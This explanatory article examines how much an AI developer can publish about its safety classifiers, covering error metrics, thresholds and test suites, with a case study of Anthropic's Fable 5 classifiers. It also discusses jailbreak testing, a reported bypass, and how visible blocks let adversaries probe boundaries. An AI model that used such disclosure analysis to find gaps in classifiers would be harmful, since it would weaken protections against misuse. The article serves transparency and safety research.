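# Publishing a safety classifier's test results and expected classifications: what users gain and what adversaries learn

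## Safety classifiers, their tests and what can be published about them

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. AI developers use classifiers to keep models from helping people with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. Every classifier lets some harmful requests through and stops some harmless ones. In June 2026, a day after Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

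A user in that position may well ask how often this happens by mistake. The developer could answer with a percentage, and could also explain how it got that figure, which questions it meant to block, and where it draws the line between biology questions that get an answer and those that don't. The fuller answer helps the user more because a teacher or a nurse could work out whether the tool suits their job, and whether a particular block was an error worth reporting. It would also help someone who wants to get past the block, so the developer has to decide how much of it to publish.

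### What a classifier does

Classifiers differ in what they read. An input classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request that led to it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a system with an input classifier and an output classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, because an answer that looks harmless alone can look harmful when read with its request. Testers trying to break the systems found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the older one and 2 in 226,000 on the newer one. The newer system's failure rate was about half as high, but this comparison is imprecise because it rests on only two failures.

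The exchange classifier took about 50% more computing to run, so Cunningham and colleagues built a system with a lightweight first stage. That stage screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, but only the second stage can refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more mistaken flags because each one only uses extra computing time. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a reasoning model then checks against a detailed list of categories. An error rate quoted for "the classifier" may therefore belong to a stage whose errors users don't notice.

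The response to a flag also varies. The system may refuse or use a fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also mentions adding instructions that steer the model's answer and acting against the user's account. Some flags change nothing in the conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic's self-assessment system, in which the model rates a conversation just after responding, only marks the conversation for later review.

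### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier of this sort typically produces a score and blocks when the score is above a threshold. Developers often decide how many refusals they can tolerate and set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set theirs so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

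Each decision has one of four outcomes, since the input is either harmful or harmless and the classifier either blocks it or allows it. Suppose a developer tries a classifier on 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and counts the outcomes at two thresholds. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Outcome | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful, allowed | 20 | 5 |
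| Harmless, blocked | 9 | 90 |
| Harmless, allowed | 891 | 810 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier blocks. At the threshold of 0.8, it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier blocks, which here is 9 out of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that are harmful, which here is 80 out of 89, or about 90%.

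Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 95%, but it also raises the false positive rate to 10% and reduces precision to 51%, so nearly half of the blocked requests are harmless. The classifier now blocks 15 more harmful requests and 81 more harmless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the 15 harmful requests could have led to, which the counts don't measure.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. It is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, so a biology student can use it to estimate how often legitimate questions will be blocked. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, and it also depends on how rare harmful requests are. A reviewer needs it to estimate how likely it is that the sender of a blocked request meant harm.

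In its July 2026 account of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic reports that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A developer can also improve the classifier itself, which can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. That figure includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate. The announcement gives no figure for false negatives, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful content and on dual-use research,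 which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

### How a developer builds a test suite

Someone has to decide which requests count as harmful before any of these rates can be measured. The taxonomy records that decision. It lists the classifier's content categories, defines each one and states how the developer intends it to be treated. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A test suite is a fixed set of example inputs for checking the classifier. Each input has an expected classification, which is the decision the developer says the classifier should give. The pass rate is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the expected classification.

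Anthropic, for example, built its nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA listed signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process. It reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

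Readers can calculate the share of harmful prompts in the test suite from those three figures. There were no false positives, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. Misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so roughly 73% of the test suite must have been harmful. An overall pass rate depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the classifier. If only 1% of the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier with the same error rates would have labelled more than 99.9% correctly.

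For dual-use requests, the expected classification is a policy choice. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, so a system that classifies requests by content alone will refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones. A pass on such a test item shows that the classifier followed the developer's policy, but not that the policy was right for the person asking.

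The expected labels sometimes come from another classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% is recall against the stronger classifier's labels, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems miss.

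The last component is the scoring method, the rules that turn decisions on test items into a published figure. A harmless request may fall inside the safety margin, where the policy is to block. If the developer records "block" as the expected classification because that is the policy, a block counts as a pass. If it records "allow" because the request is harmless, the same block counts as a failure. Anthropic calls such blocks false positives, but another developer could count them as passes and publish a higher score for an identical classifier.

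Tests of resistance to attack need even more rules. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a "serious failure" if it got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer was usable if it satisfied at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer did. Other cut-offs would have changed the count. Automated graders also introduce errors, although these were small in Anthropic's public trial of early 2025, where the company found that rerunning its grader would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a later post on safety tests, in which Anthropic advised developers to check automated graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and measure wrongful refusals alongside harmful compliance.

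### What a developer can publish

People who argue about "transparency" for classifiers often mean different things by it, such as publishing an error rate, publishing the rules, or letting others run the tests. The table lists eight things a developer could publish, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Item | What it tells a user | What it could tell an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| That a classifier exists | A refusal or a weak answer may come from a safeguard | There is a safeguard to get past |
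| Overall pass rate | Roughly how often the classifier errs | Whether an attempt is likely to be worth the effort |
| Rates by category | How often it errs in the user's own field | Which fields it protects least well |
| Scoring method | What the rates count and leave out | Which lapses the developer doesn't count as failures |
| Category definitions | What the developer means to block | Where the developer means the boundary to run |
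| Example requests with expected classifications | How the definitions apply to a request like theirs | Where the boundary runs between similar requests |
| Full test suite | A way to recheck the published rates | What the developer tests, and so what it may have overlooked |
| The threshold or the model itself | How the classifier treats their own requests, before they rely on it | The result of any number of private attempts |

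Even disclosing the first item, a safeguard's existence, has caused a dispute. Anthropic disclosed in the documentation for Fable 5 that it would degrade answers to requests aimed at developing rival frontier models, without letting users see when it did so. Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust their own measurements of the model. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic switched the next day to a fallback that users could see.

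An overall rate can mislead readers if it is worded imprecisely. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, but Anthropic's own summary of the paper calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". A reader of the summary would mistake a count of refusals for a count of errors. This does users little harm, since some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, which would make the true false positive rate, if anything, a little lower. The 2025 announcement also needs careful reading. Its headline figure, that over 95% of 10,000 artificial attack prompts failed, is for the model and the classifiers together; the model alone refused 14%.

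Rates by category matter because an average can hide a field in which the product barely works. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the firm's overall index when the fallback model's answers were included and 74.92% when refusals were counted as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56%. These are scores for the model, not pass rates for its classifier, but a chemist who saw only the overall index would not have known about the drop in science. However, if one category had a recall of 60%, publishing that number might help an adversary more than publishing any definition would, even though rates are higher in the table.

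Example requests reveal a good deal more about a classifier than category definitions do, although the two look alike. A definition names a kind of activity, as Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do. An example request gives actual wording, and two similar requests with opposite expected classifications show where the boundary lies far more precisely than a definition can. Puzzled users most want to see this detail, and adversaries want it for the same reason.

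Developers can't publish some test suites in full, even if they want to. The NNSA had to keep part of its knowledge classified, and it wrote its list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. By using artificial prompts, the two sides could test the classifier without the agency revealing secrets or the company sharing users' conversations.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides some direct evidence about the most revealing items. It describes what the company gave to testers from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers received documents, including the detailed content policy with specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria, that helped them "target high-value testing areas rather than searching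 blindly for weaknesses". They used live classifier scores to refine their attempts. They also had unprotected versions of the models and details of how the safeguards fit together, so we can't tell from this account how much the policy or the scores contributed alone.

OpenAI has even released classifiers that anyone may download. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that label content according to a written policy. An adversary can run them as often as they like without the developer seeing. But users supply the policy, and in its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI tells them to bring their own taxonomy, definitions and thresholds. A company could build its safeguard on a model that everyone can inspect and still keep its categories secret, or publish all its categories and keep the model private.

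## What Anthropic published about Claude Fable 5's classifiers

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it published one overall figure for how often the classifiers triggered. Over the following months it added a list of the cybersecurity activities it meant to block and allow, and later charts of block rates for specific kinds of work. In the same period it withdrew the model for almost three weeks, tightened its cybersecurity safeguards, loosened its biology safeguards, and apologised for a safeguard that users couldn't see.

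### The figures at launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

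The 5% figure counts sessions with at least one block, whether correct or mistaken, so it is not a false positive rate. A session with ten blocks counts the same as a session with one. The figure also averages over users with very different needs. Anthropic said in the same post that Fable 5 would, for the time being, fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biology teacher should have expected fallbacks far more often than a novelist, who might never have seen one.

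Complaints came quickly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and still found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In the first days, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. Anthropic wrote in August that it had deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so the classifier worked as intended, even though Anthropic also counts such blocks as false positives.

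Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a 319-page document of safety and capability tests, contains more figures on the classifiers, some from tests meant to measure something else. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, the cybersecurity classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. On average, an attempt ran for 27 turns before they flagged it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model carries out through typed commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials.

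Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block attempts to build working attacks, so 99.3% is a fair estimate of their recall on that one kind of task. Readers can't convert the 20.9% into a false positive rate, because Anthropic didn't say how many of the interrupted trials involved work it meant to block. A programmer would still have learned more from the 20.9% than from the 5% average.

The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API, the interface for software developers, and 0.49% on Claude's website. Readers could easily mistake these figures for the classifiers' false positive rate. Anthropic ran the test with the classifiers and the fallback switched on and counted the prompts that the model "declined to engage with", so if Opus 4.8 answered a harmless question that Fable 5's classifier had blocked, the test presumably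 recorded no refusal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Claude Fable 5.1, uses the same heading, but Anthropic ran that test without its production classifiers. It also reported Fable 5's rate on the website as 0.59%, a different figure from before, and attributed such differences to routine updates of its tests. The June and September figures therefore come from different test set-ups.

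Anthropic also reported the results of attacks on the cybersecurity classifiers. In a public competition on a closely similar system, participants made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on two individual tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had more success against the actual system. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to single harmful questions, but in the time available they couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task. All of this testing took place before Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block.

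### The invisible safeguard

The June system card disclosed one further safeguard, which covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with the systems that train them or with the design of specialised chips. Anthropic would weaken the answers to these requests, for instance by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings, instead of using a visible fallback. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage.

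Anthropic had published the safeguard's existence, its purpose and an estimated rate of 0.03%, which is more than many developers publish about any classifier. But outsiders couldn't check that rate, and a researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Developers learn about many false positives from user reports, but users can't report blocks they don't see.

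Goldman collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Making the safeguard visible would address Lambert's objection but not Howard's.

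Anthropic backed down within a day or so and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement from the company's developer account explaining why it had chosen invisible safeguards. Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives.

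The reasoning is that someone who sees every block learns at once that an attempt has failed and can change the next one. To withstand this, a classifier must also catch requests that only resemble the forbidden ones, some of which are harmless. If blocks are hidden, the adversary loses that signal, so a narrower classifier may be enough. On this account, visible blocks mean more false positives for users, and a spokesperson warned in Goldman's report that users might experience more of them as the company refined its classifiers.

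The argument is plausible, though Anthropic gave no measurements to support it. It also considers only the number of false positives, not the harm each one does. Invisible false positives could easily do more damage than visible ones, even if there were fewer of them. A user who sees a mistaken block can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, but a user who isn't told may base a week's work on an answer that Anthropic deliberately made worse.

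Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and logged the change at the front. Flagged requests about frontier model development now fall back visibly to an Opus model in Claude's apps. The API blocks them by default and returns a reason with a category. Users now get notice of each decision, but the revised passage omits the earlier 0.03% estimate and gives no new one. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

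### The suspension and the replacement classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

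Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed little of value to an attacker, because several less capable models produced the same results in Anthropic's own tests. It still trained a new classifier and reported that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

That 99% is recall on a single technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch, not on harmful requests in general. Anthropic published no figure for the extra interruptions, so programmers knew to expect more of them but couldn't tell whether this meant one extra block in a thousand requests or one in ten. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new version and agreed with its general claim that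 the safeguards are strong.

### The safety margin

Much of the frustration with Fable 5 comes from the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A classifier can't judge exactly how harmful each cybersecurity request is. If it blocked only the requests it judged harmful, it would misjudge some harmful ones and let them through. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that seem less risky, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. The safety margin was unusually wide for Fable 5.

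The margin also gives some protection against deliberate attacks. A weak attack may shift the boundary only slightly, so that the attacker reaches only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A stronger attack gets a particular harmful task past the classifier, and the most serious kind does so for a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as the mildest kind.

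The margin makes it as hard to count missed requests as it is to count false positives, because a request inside the margin that the classifier lets through is a miss even if it does no harm.

### The four categories

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts activities into four categories and gives the intended treatment of each.

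| Category | Intended treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block every request | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; spreading malware |
| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trustworthy users | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses); writing code that exploits a flaw |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but still block "a large fraction" | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find |
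| Benign use | Allow, although the safety margin will cause some false positives | Debugging; installing security patches; security training for staff |

Anthropic classifies activities by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. It prohibits those that help attackers far more than defenders, while acknowledging that defenders regularly do some of them too. High-risk dual-use activities are routine for security professionals, and whether they are legitimate or criminal depends on who does them and with whose permission. Anthropic therefore blocks these activities for everyone on Fable 5 and offers looser safeguards to professionals it has vetted.

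The low-risk category has no single expected classification. Anthropic expects the classifier to allow many of these requests and block many others, and it says the category overlaps considerably with the safety margin. If the classifier blocked 40 of 100 low-risk requests in a hypothetical test, anywhere from 0 to 40 of those blocks could be errors under the published policy. Similarly, a user whose scan of a public website triggers a fallback cannot use the list to show that the block was a mistake.

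The level of detail is also uneven. Of the list's 35 entries, 14 describe benign uses and only three describe low-risk dual use, the category where users most need help predicting the outcome. Searching for software vulnerabilities, for example, counts as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find the vulnerability, and as low-risk if they could. But someone who asks Fable 5 to search a program for flaws doesn't yet know what flaws it contains, let alone whether other models could easily find them. The boundary will also move whenever a competitor releases a better model, even if Anthropic doesn't change the list.

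Anthropic presents the list as its current intention and warns that the classifiers may change. The list omits related subjects such as fraud and cheating in games, some of which other classifiers block. Anthropic published no block rates with the list, so a security professional could now look up how Anthropic meant to treat an activity but not how often the classifier departed from that.

### Fewer blocks and more detailed results

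On 7 August Anthropic announced the next change, the update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and with more clinical tasks for healthcare professionals. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, which by Anthropic's own account left the model unusable for professional biology research. Experts inside and outside the company had advised on the rewritten rules. Anthropic described these rules in a few sentences and some examples, in far less detail than the cybersecurity list.

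Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity for some users. The 85% figure probably repeats the August improvement, since the Fable 5.1 system card says the new model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. A reader who took it as a further reduction would conclude that biology blocks had almost vanished. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

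The Fable 5.1 system card is where Anthropic came closest to publishing test results by category. It charts three sets of results for the cybersecurity classifiers:

- **Harmful activities.** Anthropic measured recall on the prohibited category together with high-risk dual use. Fable 5.1 reached the top of the scale.
- **Vulnerability finding.** Anthropic separated searches of source code, which defenders usually have, from searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often rely on. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches than Fable 5.
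- **Defensive coding.** On sessions that an AI grader had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked far less than Fable 5, but more than two other recent Claude models.

These results are more useful than an overall average because they separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. But a test on which a classifier gets everything right can't reveal its remaining weaknesses. Anthropic drew the vulnerability-finding sample from traffic its monitoring system had picked up, so the sample may leave out requests the system missed. The defensive sessions came from users of the older models Opus 4.7 and 4.8, who may not ask for the same things as users of Fable 5.1. An AI model labeled both samples, so a grading mistake can look like a classifier mistake or hide one.

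Anthropic had also changed which requests it intended to block. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks such searches in compiled programs. This rule is much easier to follow than July's test of what other models can find, because users know whether they have the source code. Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, and also promised significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the new classifier is better at telling prohibited requests from permitted ones. But some of the fall in blocks also comes from Anthropic's decision to permit work it used to block, which complicates the comparison with Fable 5.

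Fable 5.2 came out in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported about 55% fewer blocks in Anthropic's early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two areas account for nearly all blocks, the overall figure implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic also said the safeguards were as robust as before. Like the August figure, these percentages include both correct and mistaken blocks.

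### What Anthropic withheld

The announcements and system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cover most kinds of information a developer could publish about its classifiers, but few of them completely.

| Item | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | Share of sessions with a fallback at launch | Share of all harmless requests blocked |
| Rates by category | Recall and block rates for some cybersecurity work | Recall and false positive rate for biology |
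| Expected classifications | Intended treatment of four cybersecurity categories; a short outline for biology | A rule for deciding individual low-risk requests |
| Examples | Named activities in each cybersecurity category | Worded requests with the expected decision |
| Test items | General descriptions and the source of some samples | The requests in Anthropic's own test suites |
| Scoring method | What recall counts; the use of AI graders | The graders' instructions; how low-risk requests count |
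| Threshold | That the safety margin grew | The threshold and the size of the margin |

According to the system card, Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5, but outsiders can't check this by applying Anthropic's labels to a sample of requests, because the scoring rules are unpublished. Publishing the graders' instructions would make such a check possible without releasing any test items. However, those instructions might describe the boundary between defensive and offensive work more precisely than the public list does.

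Example requests would help users such as a hospital's security team, which can find "incident response" among the benign uses and still not know whether a request that quotes the attacker's code will pass. Anthropic listed only activities and gave no public reason for leaving out example requests. In its redeployment announcement, however, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.

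## The case for publishing results and expected classifications

People who want developers to publish more think that gaps like those in Anthropic's disclosures hurt users doing legitimate work. They also argue that outsiders find failures developers miss, that people can't hold a developer to claims they can't check, and that developers exaggerate how much adversaries would gain.

### Planning around a classifier

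Users who know what a classifier should block can plan their work accordingly. A firm that looks for vulnerabilities in compiled programs can read Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1, see that the model won't do this work, and apply for vetted access or choose another tool before it takes on a job. If the firm had only an average block rate, it would find out halfway through the job. Users also need the test results, because two classifiers with the same published rules could make mistakes at very different rates.

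Businesses that buy moderation as a service also have to choose a threshold, because these services return a score and leave that choice to the customer. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services that detect hate speech. In one test, half of the texts were hateful. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one about 83% of the time, but it classified only 62% of the texts correctly at the threshold the auditors used. Its scores separated the two kinds of text better than that threshold did, so a customer with similar material would probably have done better with a different one. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give clearer guidance on setting thresholds and to be more open about what their services get wrong.

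Plans go out of date, though, so a developer that publishes expected classifications has to keep them current. Anthropic, for example, changed its rule on vulnerability searches between July and September 2026.

### Telling an error from a policy

When a classifier blocks a harmless request, it may have misapplied the developer's policy, or the policy itself may be too broad. A user who suspects an error should report it, but one who objects to the policy has to argue for a different rule or ask for an exemption. The classifier that blocked "What is protein?" in June did what Anthropic wanted, so anyone who reported that block as a bug was actually objecting to the policy.

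European law already gives social media users some of this information. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes or restricts content must explain why in a statement of reasons, as *Trading nuance for scale?* explains. The user can then dispute the decision before an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which hears disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. These bodies need a rule to check each decision against. For a safety classifier, that rule would be the expected classification. Users also need to know that a block occurred before they can dispute it, and Anthropic's invisible safeguard prevented this until the company reversed course.

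Appeals can reveal errors to outsiders too. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, gives an example from Meta's reports. In late 2024 Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests Meta had started removing more permitted material. Davy warns against calculating precision from appeals, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal. Meta could instead estimate precision by having people check a sample of its decisions, and Davy argues it should publish the result.

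### Finding failures the developer missed

A developer tests for the failures it has thought of. If it publishes its test items with their expected classifications, outsiders can see what it left out, dispute the classifications and run the same items on other classifiers. The clearest example of such a published test set comes from academics rather than a developer.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a public test suite for classifiers that detect hate speech in English. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and listed 59 things a classifier ought to get right. They kept 29 and wrote a set of short test cases for each. Eighteen tests cover different kinds of hateful statement. The other 11 cover harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.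 Most cases come from templates, many of them with a slot for one of seven groups, so a tester can replace "women" with "Muslims" without changing the rest of the sentence. Five annotators checked every case. The team dropped any case on which two or more disagreed with the label, along with others from the same template. That left 3,728 cases, each with a single expected classification.

Röttger and colleagues ran HateCheck on two academic classifiers and two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja. The academic classifiers were copies of one language model that the team had trained on different collections of tweets. On conventional tests, each using tweets from the classifier's own collection, they had scored 70.8 and 70.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But on HateCheck sentences that were identical except for the group named, one classifier was right 35% of the time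 when the sentence was about women and 71% when it was about disabled people. The other was right 52% and 37% of the time.

Perspective did best overall, with 76.6% of cases correct, but it got 89.5% of the hateful cases right and only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It was right on 3.8% of the sentences that negate a hateful idea, for instance by saying that nobody in a certain group deserves to die. It also flagged more than four in five of the posts that denounced hate. SiftNinja, by contrast, missed 91% of the hateful cases. HateCheck's overall score can also mislead, because 69% of its cases are hateful. A program that called everything hateful would have scored 69% and beaten both academic classifiers.

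Others can reuse public test cases. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended HateCheck's design to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the larger suite to ChatGPT, which didn't exist when Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck. But a good score on such a suite shows only that a classifier lacks certain weaknesses. HateCheck also leaves out subjects such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. Dual-use requests cause the same kind of disagreement, so a developer who followed HateCheck's method to test a safety classifier would leave out many of the cases that puzzle users most.

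These systems are old: the team tested them in December 2020 and January 2021. Hartmann and colleagues' audit is more recent, though it also predates today's classifiers. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, using four labelled datasets. They measured error rates, swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences, and estimated which words contributed most to wrong decisions. The table gives error rates for four of the services on two of the datasets: Civil Comments, which contains long comments by real people, and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written and contains mostly implied hostility.

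| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

On ToxiGen, Google's service and Perspective had nearly the same overall accuracy, 62.7% and 61.6%. A customer who saw only those two numbers wouldn't know that Google's service flagged over a third of harmless texts, while Perspective flagged almost none and missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. Results for particular groups could be even worse. ToxiGen has 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385.

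Publicity evidently doesn't guarantee a fix. All five services still flagged some posts that condemned hate more than three years after HateCheck publicised that failure.

Neither team needed the developers to publish anything, since both could query the services and supply their own labels. But some providers didn't clearly define their categories, so Hartmann and colleagues had to guess which category best matched each dataset's definition of hate. A provider could therefore dismiss a bad result by saying that it had never meant to flag those texts. It couldn't use that defense if its classifier failed to match expected classifications it had published itself.

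### Comparing systems and checking claims

Customers need comparable results to choose between systems, and regulators need them to check developers' claims. The EU has tried to produce such results on a large scale. Article 15 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires reports on automated moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

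According to the European Commission, the reporting duty has applied since 17 February 2024 to all providers of intermediary services, which are companies that transmit or store other people's content, such as web hosts and social media platforms. They must report at least once a year, or twice for very large platforms and search engines. The duty fits a social network's filters better than a classifier that guards an AI model, because the model's answers aren't posts by other users. It isn't clear that the duty covers Fable 5's classifiers.

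Before the duty took effect, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that the law doesn't specify which content a platform should measure accuracy on, or who decides the right answer. They also said plain accuracy is unsuitable when one kind of content is much rarer than the other. Early reports supported these criticisms. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that each platform interpreted the requirements differently, and Davy called the accuracy information "essentially meaningless".

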